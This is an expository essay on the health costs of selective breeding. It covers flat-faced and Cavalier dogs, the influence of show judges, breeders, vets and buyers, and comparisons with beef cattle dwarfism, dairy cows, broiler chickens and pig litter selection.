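*Longevity of companion dog breeds* (McMillan, Bielby and colleagues, 2024) reduced this problem by including living dogs. It combined records of 584,734 British dogs, of which 284,734 had died. A living two-year-old counts as having survived its first two years and is left out of the calculation for later ages. The estimated median lifespan was 9.8 years for both French Bulldogs and Bulldogs and 11.6 for Pugs, compared with 12.5 for all dogs.

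This method can instead overestimate lifespans if deaths go unreported, because the researchers assumed that a dog was alive unless a source had recorded its death. Other estimates for French Bulldogs lie in between. *Health status and disease prevalences in French bulldogs in Germany* gives a median of 8.3 years from a survey of owners and cites a Swiss figure of 7.7. A loss of about three or four years compared with the average dog is therefore much more plausible than the nearly seven implied by the VetCompass figure.

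Flat-faced breeds as a group had a median lifespan of 11.2 years in McMillan's data, compared with 12.8 for breeds with medium-length faces. But age at death also depends on owners' decisions about euthanasia, which was involved in about 80% of deaths in a Kennel Club survey, *Longevity and mortality in Kennel Club registered dog breeds in the UK*. An owner who cannot pay for airway surgery may put down a dog that another owner would have kept alive.

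### Illness, inbreeding and size

Flat-faced dogs are also ill more often. In VetCompass data that McGreevy and colleagues review, flat-faced dogs had 24% more diagnosed disorders a year than crossbred dogs, after adjustment for body weight, sex, neutering and insurance. Compared with all dogs that were not flat-faced, they had higher odds of eight of the thirty most common disorders, lower odds of two, and no significant difference for the other twenty. The study counted 34 breeds as flat-faced, many of them only mildly so, so its figures probably understate the harm to the most extreme breeds.

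Swedish insurance records also show that flat-faced breeds need more veterinary care. *The effect of inbreeding, body size and morphology on health* (Bannasch, Famula and colleagues, 2021) compared breeds by how often insured dogs needed care beyond routine visits. The median was 1,829 cases per 10,000 dog-years for flat-faced breeds, 21% higher than the 1,508 for other breeds.

Bannasch and colleagues also used DNA tests from 49,378 dogs to estimate inbreeding in 227 breeds. The inbreeding coefficient is the probability that a dog's two copies of a gene come from the same ancestral copy. It is 0.0625 for the offspring of first cousins and 0.25 for the offspring of a brother and sister. The average across the breeds was 0.249. Only 12 breeds, mostly traditional regional types and recent crosses, were below 0.10.

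Breeds with an inbreeding coefficient under 0.125 needed about as much veterinary care as mixed-breed dogs. Those between 0.125 and 0.25 needed 22% more, and those above 0.25 needed 29% more. But these groups differed in other ways. When the researchers left out the flat-faced breeds and adjusted for body weight, the effect of inbreeding was smaller. For a 30-kilogram dog, going from no inbreeding to a coefficient of 0.40 added about 10% to the number of cases.

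Size mattered more. At the same level of inbreeding, a 60-kilogram dog needed 37% more care than a 5-kilogram dog. *Giant dog breeds under primary veterinary care in the UK* reports that giant dogs died at a median age of 8.94 years, and that mastiff types died about a year and a half earlier than other giants. Breeders select for size as well as shape, so some of this harm probably comes from breeding for looks.

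The link between inbreeding and health has many exceptions. Border Terriers, Basenjis and Collies are highly inbred but need little veterinary care, while Pomeranians and Malinois are less inbred but need a lot. The study also compared breed averages, so it cannot show whether the more inbred dogs within a breed are sicker. Nearly every breed is highly inbred, which leaves few outbred pedigree dogs for comparison, so inbreeding may do more harm than these figures show.

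### The Cavalier's skull and spinal cord

The Cavalier King Charles Spaniel breathes better than most flat-faced dogs, but the shape of its skull causes another disease. Breeders have selected for a distinctive head for decades, and *Clinical predictors of syringomyelia in Cavalier King Charles Spaniels with chiari-like malformation* attributes the high number of sick dogs to this selection. The base of the skull is short, and the space at the back is too small for the brain. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, presses toward the opening where the spinal cord leaves the skull, and in many dogs it bulges into that opening. Vets call this Chiari-like malformation.

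The fluid that surrounds the brain and spinal cord normally flows through the same opening. When brain tissue obstructs the opening, fluid-filled cavities can form inside the cord, a condition called syringomyelia. Researchers do not fully understand how the obstruction leads to cavities. According to *Syringomyelia*, it is also unclear why some dogs with the malformation develop them and others do not.

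Dogs with the disease often have neck pain, and some cannot bear a light touch. *Increase in Cerebellar Volume in Cavalier King Charles Spaniels with Chiari-like Malformation* describes "phantom scratching", in which a dog scratches toward its neck or shoulder without touching the skin. Some dogs develop a curved spine, weak legs or poor coordination. Others have an abnormal scan but no visible signs, so a breeder cannot identify every affected dog by watching them.

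Limpens, Smits and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of MRI-based screening and selection on the prevalence of syringomyelia*, examined scans of 2,125 Cavaliers, mainly from the Netherlands and Denmark. All but four had the malformation, and 94.6% had its most severe grade. The scans showed cavities in 28% of dogs aged one to three and in about half of older dogs. *Case Report*, on the surgical treatment of one Cavalier, cites a figure of 70% for dogs aged six or more. The difference may arise because Limpens and colleagues used scans of dogs intended for breeding, and few owners would plan to breed from a dog already in pain.

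The late onset makes the disease hard to breed out. A dog can have a clear scan at two, produce puppies and develop cavities at four. Estimates of heritability range from 0.31 to 0.37, so choosing healthy parents should still help. In the Dutch and Danish data, 340 dogs had scans of both parents. Of those with two clear parents, 25% had cavities, compared with 52% of those with two affected parents. Many of these offspring were young when scanned, so both figures would probably rise with age.

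### How much of this is the fault of breed standards?

Farrell and colleagues count 396 known or suspected inherited disorders in pedigree dogs, and about 300 of them have no direct connection with a breed standard. By number of diseases alone, standards look like a minor cause. Asher and colleagues reviewed the disorders related to standards in 2009, and Summers and colleagues reviewed the others in 2010. *Ethical Concerns about Fashionable Dog Breeding* gives many examples of the unrelated disorders, including a liver disease involving copper in Labradors, epilepsy in Jack Russell Terriers and pancreatic failure in German Shepherds. A show judge could not see most of these diseases.

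But a count of disorders greatly understates the harm from flat faces, because it includes BOAS only once, however common it is. In Liu's sample, 65% of Pugs, 59% of French Bulldogs and 51% of Bulldogs had BOAS at a clinically significant grade. Some of the dogs were patients referred for breathing trouble, which raises the figures a little, but they made up less than a fifth of those sampled in any breed.

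But BOAS also has causes other than a flat face. Tomlinson, O'Neill and colleagues (2024), in *BOAS in the Boston Terrier*, found that 37.5% of 104 Boston Terriers were at grade 0 and only one was at grade 3. Boston Terriers are related to Bulldogs and French Bulldogs and have muzzles at least as short, so something else about their airways must be better. The Norwich Terrier has a head of ordinary proportions but suffers from blocked upper airways, which geneticists have linked to a variant of the gene ADAMTS3. The same variant is common in Bulldogs and French Bulldogs, and may be making their breathing worse than their shape alone would.

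Many pedigree breeds also live long. Of the 155 breeds in McMillan's data, 73 had a longer median lifespan than crossbred dogs and 40 had a shorter one. The median was 15.4 years for Lancashire Heelers and 14.2 for Border Terriers. In *Yorkshire Terriers under primary veterinary care in the UK*, the median age at death was 13.56 years. The comparison with crossbreds is imperfect because many crossbred records came from rehoming charities, but it shows that dogs from a breed with a written standard can live long lives.

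The harm depends on the shape the breed standard requires. *Conformational eyelid disorders in dogs under primary veterinary care in the UK* reports that Huskies, Greyhounds, Border Collies and Whippets, which have kept a more natural shape, have fewer eyelid disorders than crossbred dogs. Flat-faced breeds and breeds with heavy skin folds tend to have more.

Even a long-lived breed can suffer from its shape. Miniature Dachshunds have a median lifespan of 14.0 years, but Dachshunds are prone to spinal disc disease, which can leave a dog in pain or unable to walk for part of its life.

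## Why did the people judging the dogs not correct the harm?

Warnings about show breeds are almost as old as dog shows. In 1868 Charles Darwin wrote that some breeds' peculiarities "may be called monstrosities", including the head and under-hanging jaw of the Bulldog and the Pug. His point was that such features had probably appeared suddenly and that people could then increase and fix them by selection, though McGreevy and colleagues quote the passage as an early warning. *Inherited defects in pedigree dogs* (Asher and colleagues, 2009) mentions a suggestion of Darwin's that is closer to a health warning, that Scottish deerhounds had muscular defects because of their great size.

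In the early 1900s, people in the breeding world warned plainly that the Bulldog's "typical points" made it more prone to disease and produced "cripples and deformities" with "a sadly shortened duration of life". In 1963 the Kennel Club itself asked British small-animal vets to investigate physical defects in pedigree dogs.

In *Some Practical Solutions to Welfare Problems in Dog Breeding*, McGreevy and Nicholas (1999) listed five faults in dog breeding. The first was that some breed standards worked against the dogs' welfare. They cited a Bulldog standard from before 1987 that said of the skull "the larger the better", although Bulldog puppies' heads were often too large for a normal birth. The second was that breeders did little to select for traits that would improve welfare, and the third was that some inherited defects were far too common. Fourth, some breeds were so small that breeders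 could hardly avoid mating relatives. In Australia, 21 of 174 breeds had fewer than 20 new registrations in 1998. Fifth, vets might have financial reasons not to reduce inherited disease. McGreevy (2007) repeated the list in *Breeding for quality of life*.

Today's judges know about the problem too. *Awareness, experiences, and opinions by owners, breeders, show judges, and veterinarians* (Åsbjer, Hedhammar and Engdahl, 2024) reports a survey of 118 show judges, 1,551 breeders, 557 vets and 1,602 other dog owners in Sweden. Of the judges, 85% had heard a lot about health problems linked to short noses, and the other 15% had heard a little. Yet only 26% of the judges fully agreed that these problems seriously threatened the dogs' health, and another 50% partly agreed, while 95% of the vets fully agreed. Fewer than half of the invited judges and about a fifth of the invited vets completed the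 survey, so these percentages are rough, but the gap between the two groups is very large.

### What a judge can see in the ring

A judge can assess a dog's shape, coat and gait in two or three minutes, but does not see the dog sleep, run on a hot day or give birth. McGreevy and colleagues describe dogs with BOAS that sleep sitting up, or with an object in the mouth to keep the airway open. They also cite a heat test in which researchers had to withdraw 5 of 52 flat-faced dogs because of breathing distress, but none of the 53 other dogs. A judge would see little of this in a cool show hall.

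McGreevy and Nicholas contrast show dogs with racing greyhounds, which have to perform on the track and have fewer bone and joint problems than other breeds of similar size. They add that a gambler would be foolish to bet on a dog after seeing it only in the parade ring.

The Swedish survey suggests that judges and vets also see different dogs. Among judges who had assessed flat-faced breeds in 2019, 27% said they had judged a dog with health problems linked to its shape, while 95% of vets who had treated such breeds that year had seen at least one. Owners take sick dogs to the vet and presumably keep many of them out of shows. This may be why 32% of judges but only 2% of vets thought the problems had become less common. Most vets thought they had become more common, although vets would also see more cases if the number of flat-faced dogs grew and the share of sick dogs stayed the same.

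But a short muzzle is easy to see, and a judge who knows the risk could mark it down. In the survey, though, 59% of judges agreed at least partly that breeders should follow the breed standard even if it can be associated with health problems, compared with 7% of vets.

Proschowsky and colleagues suggest that judges may also be drawn to exaggeration without intending it. Animal behavior researchers call an exaggerated signal a "supernormal stimulus" when it provokes a stronger response than the natural one. In a ring full of similar dogs, the one with the most extreme features may get the most attention and win. This explanation is plausible, but they do not test it.

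### When noisy breathing seems normal

Owners see far more of a dog than a judge does, but many do not regard what they see as a problem. *Do dog owners perceive the clinical signs related to conformational inherited disorders* (Packer, Hendricks and Burn, 2012) surveyed the owners of 285 dogs of 68 breeds that had come to the Royal Veterinary College's referral hospital over five months for various non-emergency reasons. Owners reported how often their dog had difficulty breathing and what noises it made in four situations, and their answers gave a score out of 40. They then said whether the dog had, or had ever had, "breathing problems".

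The researchers classed 31 of the dogs as having BOAS, either after a diagnosis or because of their breathing score, skull shape and narrow nostrils. Their owners gave them a median score of 20, yet 58% said their dog did not have a breathing problem. One owner answered, "(No,) but he is a Pug!" According to the college's press release, *Worrying numbers of 'short-nosed' dog owners* (2012), all 31 dogs snored, some of them while awake, compared with less than 2% of the unaffected dogs. More than two thirds had trouble breathing during exercise every day.

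The sample had only 31 dogs, so the true share could be from about 40% to 75%. The owners had taken their dogs to a specialist hospital, so they may have been more attentive than most. They had noticed the signs, because the researchers identified the sick dogs partly from their descriptions. They seem to have compared their Pugs with other Pugs, much as a show judge does, and concluded that their dogs were fine.

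Familiarity may affect judges in the same way. In the Swedish survey, 27% of the judges who assessed flat-faced breeds denied that the health problems were a serious threat, compared with 11% of those who judged only other breeds. The groups were small (73 and 45 judges), and people who like flat-faced dogs may be more likely to choose to judge them.

Experience of illness may have the opposite effect. Among Swedish owners of flat-faced dogs, 90% of those who had owned a dog with health problems agreed at least partly that such problems were a serious threat, compared with 69% of the others. Perhaps having a sick dog changed their minds, or worried owners were quicker to recognize the signs. Åsbjer and colleagues also cite research finding that owners whose flat-faced dog had health problems were less likely to get another of the same breed.

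General knowledge of the risks has less effect. *Why Are You Keeping a Brachycephalic Dog?* (2026), based on interviews with owners, reports that years of campaigns in German-speaking countries had made people well aware of the diseases, but that many owners thought their own dog was an exception. They pointed to a responsible breeder, quiet breathing at rest or good stamina on walks, and often dismissed snoring as typical of the breed.

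### Who has a reason to keep quiet?

Vets see the sick dogs, so they are well placed to object. In 1999 McGreevy and Nicholas asked whether the money vets earn by treating inherited disorders discourages them from trying to control them. Caesarean sections are a clear example, because the vet charges for the operation and the breeder passes the cost on to the puppy buyers. McGreevy and colleagues add other pressures on vets: clients love their dogs, some vets own, breed or show such dogs themselves, and parts of the profession have close ties with kennel clubs.

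These are reasons why vets might keep quiet, but neither article measures whether vets who earn more from flat-faced dogs say less. In an anonymous questionnaire, almost 95% of the Swedish vets fully supported a ban on breeding from dogs with noses short enough to raise the risk of health problems, and 37% fully supported a ban on breeding short-nosed dogs altogether. Telling a client not to buy a Pug is harder. McGreevy and colleagues cite research in which British vets described consultations with prospective buyers of flat-faced dogs as a recurring source of moral distress. So income probably affects how hard the profession pushes for change more than it affects what individual vets believe.

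Breeders may have more to lose, because they may have spent years producing dogs of the type that judges reward. The historian Harriet Ritvo, whom Proschowsky and colleagues quote, wrote that a judge who chose a winner also endorsed its family as breeding stock and set a type for other breeders to aim at. If judges began to favor longer muzzles, the most successful flat-faced lines would win much less often. In the Swedish survey, 36% of people who bred flat-faced dogs opposed further measures, compared with 9% of other breeders, though some of the people who bred flat-faced dogs may sincerely believe that their dogs are healthy.

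Few judges are independent of the breeders they would need to correct. Of the 118 Swedish judges, 114 were breeders too. But being breeders cannot fully explain the judges' views, because about half of them opposed a ban on breeding from dogs with harmfully short noses, compared with only 13% of breeders in general. Loyalty to the breed standard may matter more to judges than any money they make from puppies.

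### What do buyers want?

A breeder who produced longer-faced Pugs would still have to sell them. Ghirlanda, Acerbi and colleagues (2013), in *Fashion vs. Function in Cultural Evolution*, tested whether people choose breeds that make good, healthy pets. They used American Kennel Club registrations from 1926 to 2005, covering more than 50 million dogs of about 150 breeds, to compare each breed's popularity with its behavior, lifespan and inherited disorders.

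In one study, a breed's popularity was largely unrelated to its behavior. None of 56 correlations between measures of popularity and traits such as trainability and aggression was significant after correction for the number of tests. Longer-lived breeds were no more popular than others, and breeds with more inherited disorders were more popular. Fashion seems a better explanation for swings like that of the Irish Setter, whose registrations rose from about 2,500 in 1961 to over 60,000 in 1974 and fell to about 3,000 by 1986.

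Popular breeds may appear to have more inherited disorders partly because vets and geneticists probably find more diseases in breeds they see often. That wouldn't explain why longer-lived breeds were no more popular. Breeds with more disorders tended to lose popularity between 1996 and 2005, but the number of disorders explained only about 10% of the variation in how popularity changed.

In *Italians Can Resist Everything, Except Flat-Faced Dogs!* (2025), 78% of 320 owners of flat-faced dogs said they had known about the breathing disorders before getting their dog, yet 95% liked the flat face and 89% liked its human-like look. *Ethical Concerns about Fashionable Dog Breeding* links this appeal to the "baby schema", the infant-like features that make adults feel protective.

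But owners also choose dogs for their behavior. In the Italian survey, 94% of owners said behavior had influenced their choice, compared with 74% for looks. McGreevy and colleagues cite studies in which dogs with shorter skulls were better at following a pointing finger and more inclined to make eye contact. An owner may therefore choose another Pug because the last one was good company, even if it was often ill.

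Some owners also choose flat-faced breeds because they want a dog that needs little exercise, and sellers promote these breeds as suited to apartments. A dog that is too breathless to run can look calm, so a sign of disease can make it more appealing to buyers.

### Do judges or buyers drive the harm?

Judges seem to have little influence on which breeds people buy. Herzog and Elias (2004), in *Effects of winning the Westminster Kennel Club Dog Show on breed popularity*, compared breeds' registrations in the five years before and the five years after they won best in show. The trend in registrations did not change significantly after a win, and registrations of winning breeds did not grow faster than those of similar breeds that had not won.

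Judges have had more influence on how dogs within a breed look, because breeders used the winners as sires. But judges did not create the flat face. Darwin described the heads of Bulldogs and Pugs only nine years after the first documented dog show, and five years before the Kennel Club existed. Shows probably exaggerated a feature that people already liked.

Most dogs now come from breeders outside the clubs. The Danish Kennel Club's share of newly registered dogs in Denmark fell from 63.5% in 1994 to 31.8% in 2023. Proschowsky and colleagues report that the share is lower for breeds kept mainly as companions. VIN's *How Do Inherited Diseases Affect Our Practice?* reports that in many countries fewer than 20% of apparently purebred dogs come from breeders associated with a national kennel club or breed club.

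The French Bulldog is the clearest case of a breed over which show judges have little influence. In 2019 it made up 7% of British dogs under a year old, more than any other breed, but few of its registered litters have a prize-winning parent. If judges began to reward longer muzzles, most French Bulldog breeders would have little reason to respond. Dogs with extreme features can also become fashionable without judges, as when influencers promote "tea-cup" Chihuahuas.

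For French Bulldogs, buyers and their suppliers now matter more than judges. Judges and breed clubs still have an indirect influence, because they helped create the public's idea of what the breed looks like. But reform within the clubs will not reach most of the dogs unless buyers want something different. In *Perception of dog health and attitudes towards BOAS grading among Danish owners*, Proschowsky, Springer and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that breathing tests can change breeding only if people ask for healthier dogs.

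Show breeders can fairly reply to their critics that responsible breeders test their dogs more than commercial sellers do. Some kennel and breed clubs refuse to register puppies unless the breeder has met health requirements, and common screening programs cover hips, elbows, eyes and hearts. These rules don't apply to people who sell puppies without pedigrees. The Swedish judges' experience also fits the idea that show dogs are healthier than the rest of their breed.

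However, the requirements vary widely between countries and breeds, and a hip X-ray doesn't show how well a dog breathes. Few British Bulldogs have taken the exercise test for breathing, and most Pekingese had signs of BOAS in a British study that tested many of its dogs at shows or health-testing days. Show breeders may well test more than commercial sellers, but this doesn't mean their flat-faced dogs breathe well.

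## What happened to farm animals bred for show judges and for yield?

From the 1930s to the 1950s, American show judges favored small, compact beef cattle, and an inherited form of dwarfism spread through the herds. This happened even though beef farmers sell cattle by weight and lose money when a fashion makes the animals grow badly. A Pug's owner has no such financial reason to resist a fashion that leaves the dog short of breath.

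### Short cattle and the dwarf gene

The taste for short cattle began with a practical aim. Derry (2022), in *North American Beef Breeding and the Modernization of the International Cattle Breeding*, traces it to British breeders who tried from about 1820 to produce cattle that matured earlier. American breeders believed that a smaller adult gave tender beef at a lower cost. Agricultural colleges taught this theory and judges applied it. Some ranchers thought very short Herefords fattened more easily, although this was hard to prove. A historian Derry quotes also described compact cattle as "more loveable to the ringside".

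Show cattle became much smaller in the first half of the twentieth century. On Pasture's *From Big to Small to Big to Small* (2016), a picture history by the animal scientist and cattle judge Harlan Ritchie, describes a Chicago champion steer from the start of the century that weighed 1,430 pounds at 25 months. The Denver champion of 1948 weighed 895 pounds, and its back came up to the showman's belt. Photographers put straw under some cattle to make them look shorter than they were. Buyers paid $100,000 for a half interest in a bull so low that the hair on its underside nearly touched the grass.

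By the early 1950s, dwarf calves had become alarmingly common. Breeders called them "snorters" because their short, dished heads and large tongues made them struggle noisily for breath. Many died at birth or soon after. The survivors grew to about half the normal size, staggered and often died of bloat, according to Time's *Sinister Gene*.

The dwarfism was recessive, so carriers of one faulty copy were healthy. *Dwarfism in Beef Cattle and the Influence of Dwarfism Genes on Physiological* (Curl, Comfort and Lasley, 1961) describes a test in which matings between carriers produced 417 calves. Of these, 25.6% were dwarfs, very close to the 25% expected from a single recessive gene. Some researchers at the time still suspected that several genes were involved.

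The dwarfism gene became more common in cattle even though it killed calves or left them unfit for breeding, apparently because it also changed the look of healthy carriers. Derry reports that carriers as a group had shorter legs and matured earlier than other cattle, as judges wanted. Stratton, Gregory and colleagues concluded in *Inheritance of bovine dwarfism and the detection of heterozygotes* (1953) that breeders "definitely, though unconsciously" favored carriers as sires. High, in *Relationship of body measurements to genotypes for bovine dwarfism as estimated from* (1955), agreed that carriers seemed to have an advantage but considered the reason unknown.

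A simple model shows how such a preference keeps a harmful gene in a breed. Suppose dwarfs never breed, and non-carriers leave a fraction s fewer calves than carriers because breeders pass them over. If the animals mate at random, the faulty share of all copies of the gene settles at

q = s / (1 + s)

If s is 0.2, q is about 0.17, so about 3% of calves are dwarfs (q²) and 29% of the healthy animals are carriers. Breeders cannot fix this by choosing still more carriers, because two carrier parents produce, on average, one dwarf, two carriers and one non-carrier in every four calves.

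Nobody knows how common carriers were, because breeders quietly got rid of their dwarfs. Time gives estimates of up to 7% dwarfs in the beef breeds and 12% in some herds. Under random mating, 7% would mean that about 42% of healthy animals were carriers, and 12% would mean about half. But for a whole breed to stay at 7%, non-carriers would have to leave 36% fewer calves than carriers, which seems like too strong a preference for carriers.

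A 1956 survey that Derry cites suggests a lower figure of about 50,000 dwarf-producing Herefords in the United States, still far more than in the other two main beef breeds. Breeders registered 422,000 Herefords in 1955 alone, according to *A Quantitative Genetic Analysis of the Ancestry of Neil Trask Line Bred* (Simmons, 2019), so 50,000 would be a fairly small part of the breed. But if the survey counted only cattle that had already produced a dwarf, it missed every carrier that had never been mated to another carrier. Simmons writes that most of the prominent Hereford breeders had carriers in their herds.

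Popular sires also spread the gene, as they do in dogs. One researcher traced the Hereford defect back to a single bull born in 1899. Among Angus cattle, dwarfism became associated with the Sunbeam herd in Oklahoma, whose animals Americans bought eagerly in the 1930s and 1940s. Canadians mostly didn't buy them, and a researcher who studied Angus pedigrees for forty years could confirm only eight dwarf calves in Canada. The effects of judges' preferences and popular sires are hard to separate, because a bull that won prizes was more likely to become a popular sire.

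Show judges said they could recognize carriers by eye, but Derry reports that they were right only half the time. Stratton and colleagues thought that measuring the profile of a bull's head would be much more accurate. The reliable method was to mate a bull to at least 15 carrier cows. Each calf of a carrier bull and a carrier cow has a three in four chance of being normal, so the chance that all 15 are normal and the bull goes undetected is 0.75^15, or about 1.3%. Each test took a long time and almost always produced dwarfs when the bull was a carrier.

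In 1956 a group of breeders asked the American Angus Association to stop researching dwarfism and collecting the pedigrees of carriers. The association continued, but according to its own account, the appeal of small, compact cattle hampered support for eliminating the defect. Some breeders doctored pedigrees to hide a connection with Sunbeam cattle. Hereford breeders, who had the worst problem, destroyed whole family lines, including some that were only suspected of carrying the defect. By 1970 dwarf Herefords had almost disappeared.

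Some of the replacements came from Line 1, a herd that judges would have disliked. Government scientists in Montana had started this closed herd of Herefords in 1934 and selected the cattle for rapid growth and other measured traits. AgResearch Magazine's *Beefing Up Herefords With Line 1* reports that the cattle were lanky and unpopular but did not carry the dwarf gene. The gene's absence was probably partly luck, since the herd descended from two half-brother bulls and 50 cows. But even if the gene had been there, selection for growth would not have favored it the way selection for short legs did.

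### Taller than the exhibitor

The change of direction began before most people at the shows were ready for it. According to the American Angus Association (2025), Ritchie judged a show in the early 1960s and chose a champion bull that nobody else expected to win, and the crowd was too puzzled to cheer.

Commercial farmers had good reasons to want a different type of cattle. Feedlots, where cattle eat grain before slaughter, could not get compact cattle to the desired weight without making them too fat. In 1965 the government introduced a grading system that drew attention to the wasted fat. Dwarfism had also hurt the reputation of small cattle. In 1969 a judge at the International in Chicago chose a crossbred steer as champion, the first crossbred to win a major show in modern times, and another judge chose an unusually large Canadian Angus bull.

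These were sensible choices, and Ritchie thought the steer would still be outstanding decades later. But judges kept rewarding larger cattle for almost twenty years. On Pasture shows champion steers of the early 1980s that were taller than their exhibitors, and one champion bull that was 65 inches tall. Breeders measure skeletal size with a frame score, which is based on hip height and normally runs from 1 to 11. Show cattle of the 1950s often scored below 1, and by 1990 the winners averaged 10 or more.

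People inside the shows could see the problem and still go along with it. One reader of On Pasture recalled telling his judging coach in the late 1970s that the cattle were getting too tall and too slow to mature. The coach, a respected judge, disagreed and said a student who wanted to win had to favor that type of animal. This is only one person's memory, but it suggests how contests can train new judges to repeat older judges' preferences.

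Meatpackers began complaining in the 1970s that carcasses were too heavy. In 1987 the packing company Excel published the specifications it wanted, with more emphasis on muscle, and in 1988 an industry conference recommended a more moderate frame. The frame scores of Denver's champion Angus bulls then fell from about 10 in 1988 to 7.3 in 1994 and just over 6 in 1996. Dog breeding has no comparable large buyer that pays less for exaggerated animals.

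The harm from tall cattle is less well documented than the harm from the dwarf gene. In *Purebred Cattle*, Hawkins and Ritchie list concerns about carcass size, the cost of feeding large animals and the efficient use of resources. These concerns are mainly about money and don't show whether the tall cattle were less healthy.

### Do bigger dairy cows last longer?

An experiment on dairy cows tested the effects of size more directly. In 1966 the University of Minnesota paired 60 Holsteins, mostly half-sisters by the same bull, and randomly assigned them to a large line and a small line. Every year, from bulls in the better half of the breed for milk production, the researchers chose the three expected to have the largest daughters for the large line and the three expected to have the smallest for the small line. Both lines lived in the same barn under the same management.

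The cows' size made no difference to how much milk they gave. *Productive life and reasons for disposal of Holstein cows selected for large* (Hansen, Cole and colleagues, 1999) found that cows bred to be small stayed productive for 87.7 days (15.4%) longer than those bred to be large, counting up to six years, which implies productive lives of about 657 and 570 days. The small cows also needed fewer inseminations to become pregnant during their first lactation, the period of milk production after a calving. Fewer of them left the herd because of bad legs and feet, but more left because of poor udders.

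Later records from the same experiment covered cows born between 1983 and 1997. After first calving, the large cows averaged 615 kilograms and the small ones 556. During their first lactation, 14.6% of the large cows had a displaced stomach, compared with 5.6% of the small ones. Health care during that lactation cost an average of $62 for the large cows and $41 for the small ones.

This evidence comes from one herd, but the random assignment and shared barn make it unlikely that feed or housing explains the difference. It conflicts with Mississippi State University Extension's teaching to young judges that larger body size is linked to a longer herd life. Breeders and judges nevertheless kept favoring size. Even in the small line, the cows' average weight rose from 464 kilograms in the early years to 556, because the smallest bulls available still came from a breed that was getting bigger.

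### Chickens that outgrow their legs

Companies bred the modern meat chicken mainly for measured traits, such as weight at a fixed age and the feed needed to reach it, with little influence from show judges. Zuidhof, Schneider and colleagues (2014), in *Growth, efficiency, and yield of commercial broilers from 1957, 1978, and 2005*, raised three strains side by side on the same feed. Two came from flocks that scientists had kept without further selection since 1957 and 1978, and the third was a commercial strain from 2005. At 56 days, the 1957 birds weighed 905 grams on average, the 1978 birds 1,808 grams and the 2005 birds 4,202 grams.

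Because the birds ate the same feed, nearly all of this difference is genetic. *Growth, livability, and feed conversion of 1957 versus 2001 broilers* (Havenstein, Ferket and Qureshi, 2003) also compared feeds, with birds of both strains raised on either a typical 1957 diet or a 2001 diet. At 42 days, the 1957 strain averaged 539 grams on the 1957 diet, and the 2001 strain averaged 2,672 grams on the 2001 diet. The researchers attributed 85 to 90% of the increase to breeding and the rest to nutrition.

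Many of the fast-growing birds walk badly. In *Leg disorders in broiler chickens*, Knowles, Kestin and colleagues (2008) scored the gait of about 51,000 birds in 176 British flocks from 0 (normal) to 5 (unable to stand). At an average age of 40 days, 27.6% of the birds had poor locomotion (a score of 3 or more) and 3.3% could hardly walk. The figures were probably higher before culling, since farmers are expected to remove badly lame birds.

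Management also contributed to lameness. Gait was worse in flocks with shorter periods of darkness and in more crowded flocks, and it also varied with strain and feed. Farmers could therefore reduce lameness without changing the strain. But nearly all the flocks were fast-growing strains, so comparing them cannot show how much less lameness there would be with a much slower-growing one. Comparing Pugs with each other has the same limitation. Knowles and colleagues concluded that the main risk factors were those linked to growth rate, and some of the management changes that reduced lameness also slow growth.

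### More milk, fewer pregnancies

The average American dairy cow gave about 7,000 pounds of milk in 1960 and about 18,200 in 2000, according to the US Department of Agriculture. Fertility fell in many countries later in this period. *Declining fertility in dairy cattle* (Royal, Darwash and colleagues, 2000) found that 55.6% of first inseminations in Britain led to pregnancy between 1975 and 1982, but only 39.7% did between 1995 and 1998.

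These figures alone cannot show that breeding was responsible. Farmers also changed cows' feed and housing, and herds grew, so each cow may have received less attention. In Britain, Holsteins also replaced many of the older Friesians.

A second set of Holsteins in Minnesota helps to separate these causes. In the 1960s, researchers paired cows of similar genetic merit and divided them into two lines. Crooker explains in *Unique herd of Holsteins could help increase resistance to mastitis* that the researchers bred one line to bulls with high genetic merit for milk, so it kept pace with the rest of the breed. They bred the other line with semen from 1960s bulls and later from those bulls' sons, which kept its genetics roughly unchanged.

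In *What 1960's Holstein genetics look like today* (Achen, 2018), the herd's manager, Brad Heins, says the old-style cows are smaller, fatter, more fertile and healthier. They give about 40 pounds of milk a day, some 60 pounds less than modern Holsteins. Heins is summarizing experience, not reporting a trial, and the modern cows may not all have had the same feed. An earlier study of the Minnesota lines found that, in their first lactation, cows bred for milk cost $28.22 more in health care than the unselected cows, mostly because of mastitis, an infection of the udder.

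Breeding for milk had side effects, but the way farmers kept their cows also contributed to the national decline in fertility. Breeders later reversed much of the genetic decline.

### Counting piglets that die

Selecting sows for the number of piglets born can go badly, though it seemed an obvious choice to pig breeders who wanted sows to raise more piglets. Johnson, Nielsen and Casey (1999) show this in *Responses in ovulation rate, embryonal survival, and litter traits in swine*. They selected pigs in Nebraska for 14 generations. For the first 11, they selected for a combination of the number of eggs released and the share of embryos that survived to mid-pregnancy. For the last three, they selected for the number of fully formed piglets, including those born dead. They bred a control line from randomly chosen parents.

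By the end, selected sows produced three more fully formed piglets per litter than control sows, but only 1.4 of the extra three were alive at birth. The piglets were also lighter. Selection had greatly increased the proxy, litter size at birth, but the number of piglets that survived to weaning, which was the real goal, fell slightly.

Crowding partly explains the deaths. Piglets share the womb's space and blood supply, so those in larger litters tend to be born smaller, and small newborns lose heat quickly and compete badly for a teat. The selected line was also more inbred than the control line, which may have contributed. Johnson and colleagues recommended that breeders emphasize the number of piglets born alive, and perhaps their weight.

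Selection for output can also change parts of the body that nobody is trying to change. *Evolution under intensive industrial breeding* (Haruda, Evin and colleagues, 2025) compared 135 skulls of two German pig breeds and wild boar from the early twentieth century and the present. Twentieth-century breeders selected for fertility, carcass size and lean meat, and ignored the shape of the head. Yet the skulls of the two pig breeds changed and became more alike, while those of the wild boar stayed the same. Both breeds lost the upturned tip of the nasal bone that had given the older pigs a flat, upright nose. The pigs' diet and housing also changed over the century, which may explain some of this. There is no sign that the new shape harms them.

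### Where does the extra output come from?

Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998), in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, reviewed more than 100 reports of problems in highly productive chickens, pigs and dairy cattle, including poor fertility, weak legs, heart failure and vulnerability to disease. They explained the pattern with a theory that the animal breeder Rolf Beilharz and colleagues had proposed in 1993. Under this theory, an animal has limited resources, and those it uses for production aren't available for anything else.

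In an invented example, a cow takes in 100 units of energy a day. She uses 35 to maintain her body and 45 to make milk, which leaves 20 for reproduction, fighting infection and building up reserves. Breeders then raise her daughters' milk to 70 units. The daughters have a bigger appetite and take in 115, but after using 35 for maintenance and 70 for milk, they have only 10 left, half as much as their mother. A cow in this position may cope in a quiet, clean barn but become ill or fail to conceive when something goes wrong.

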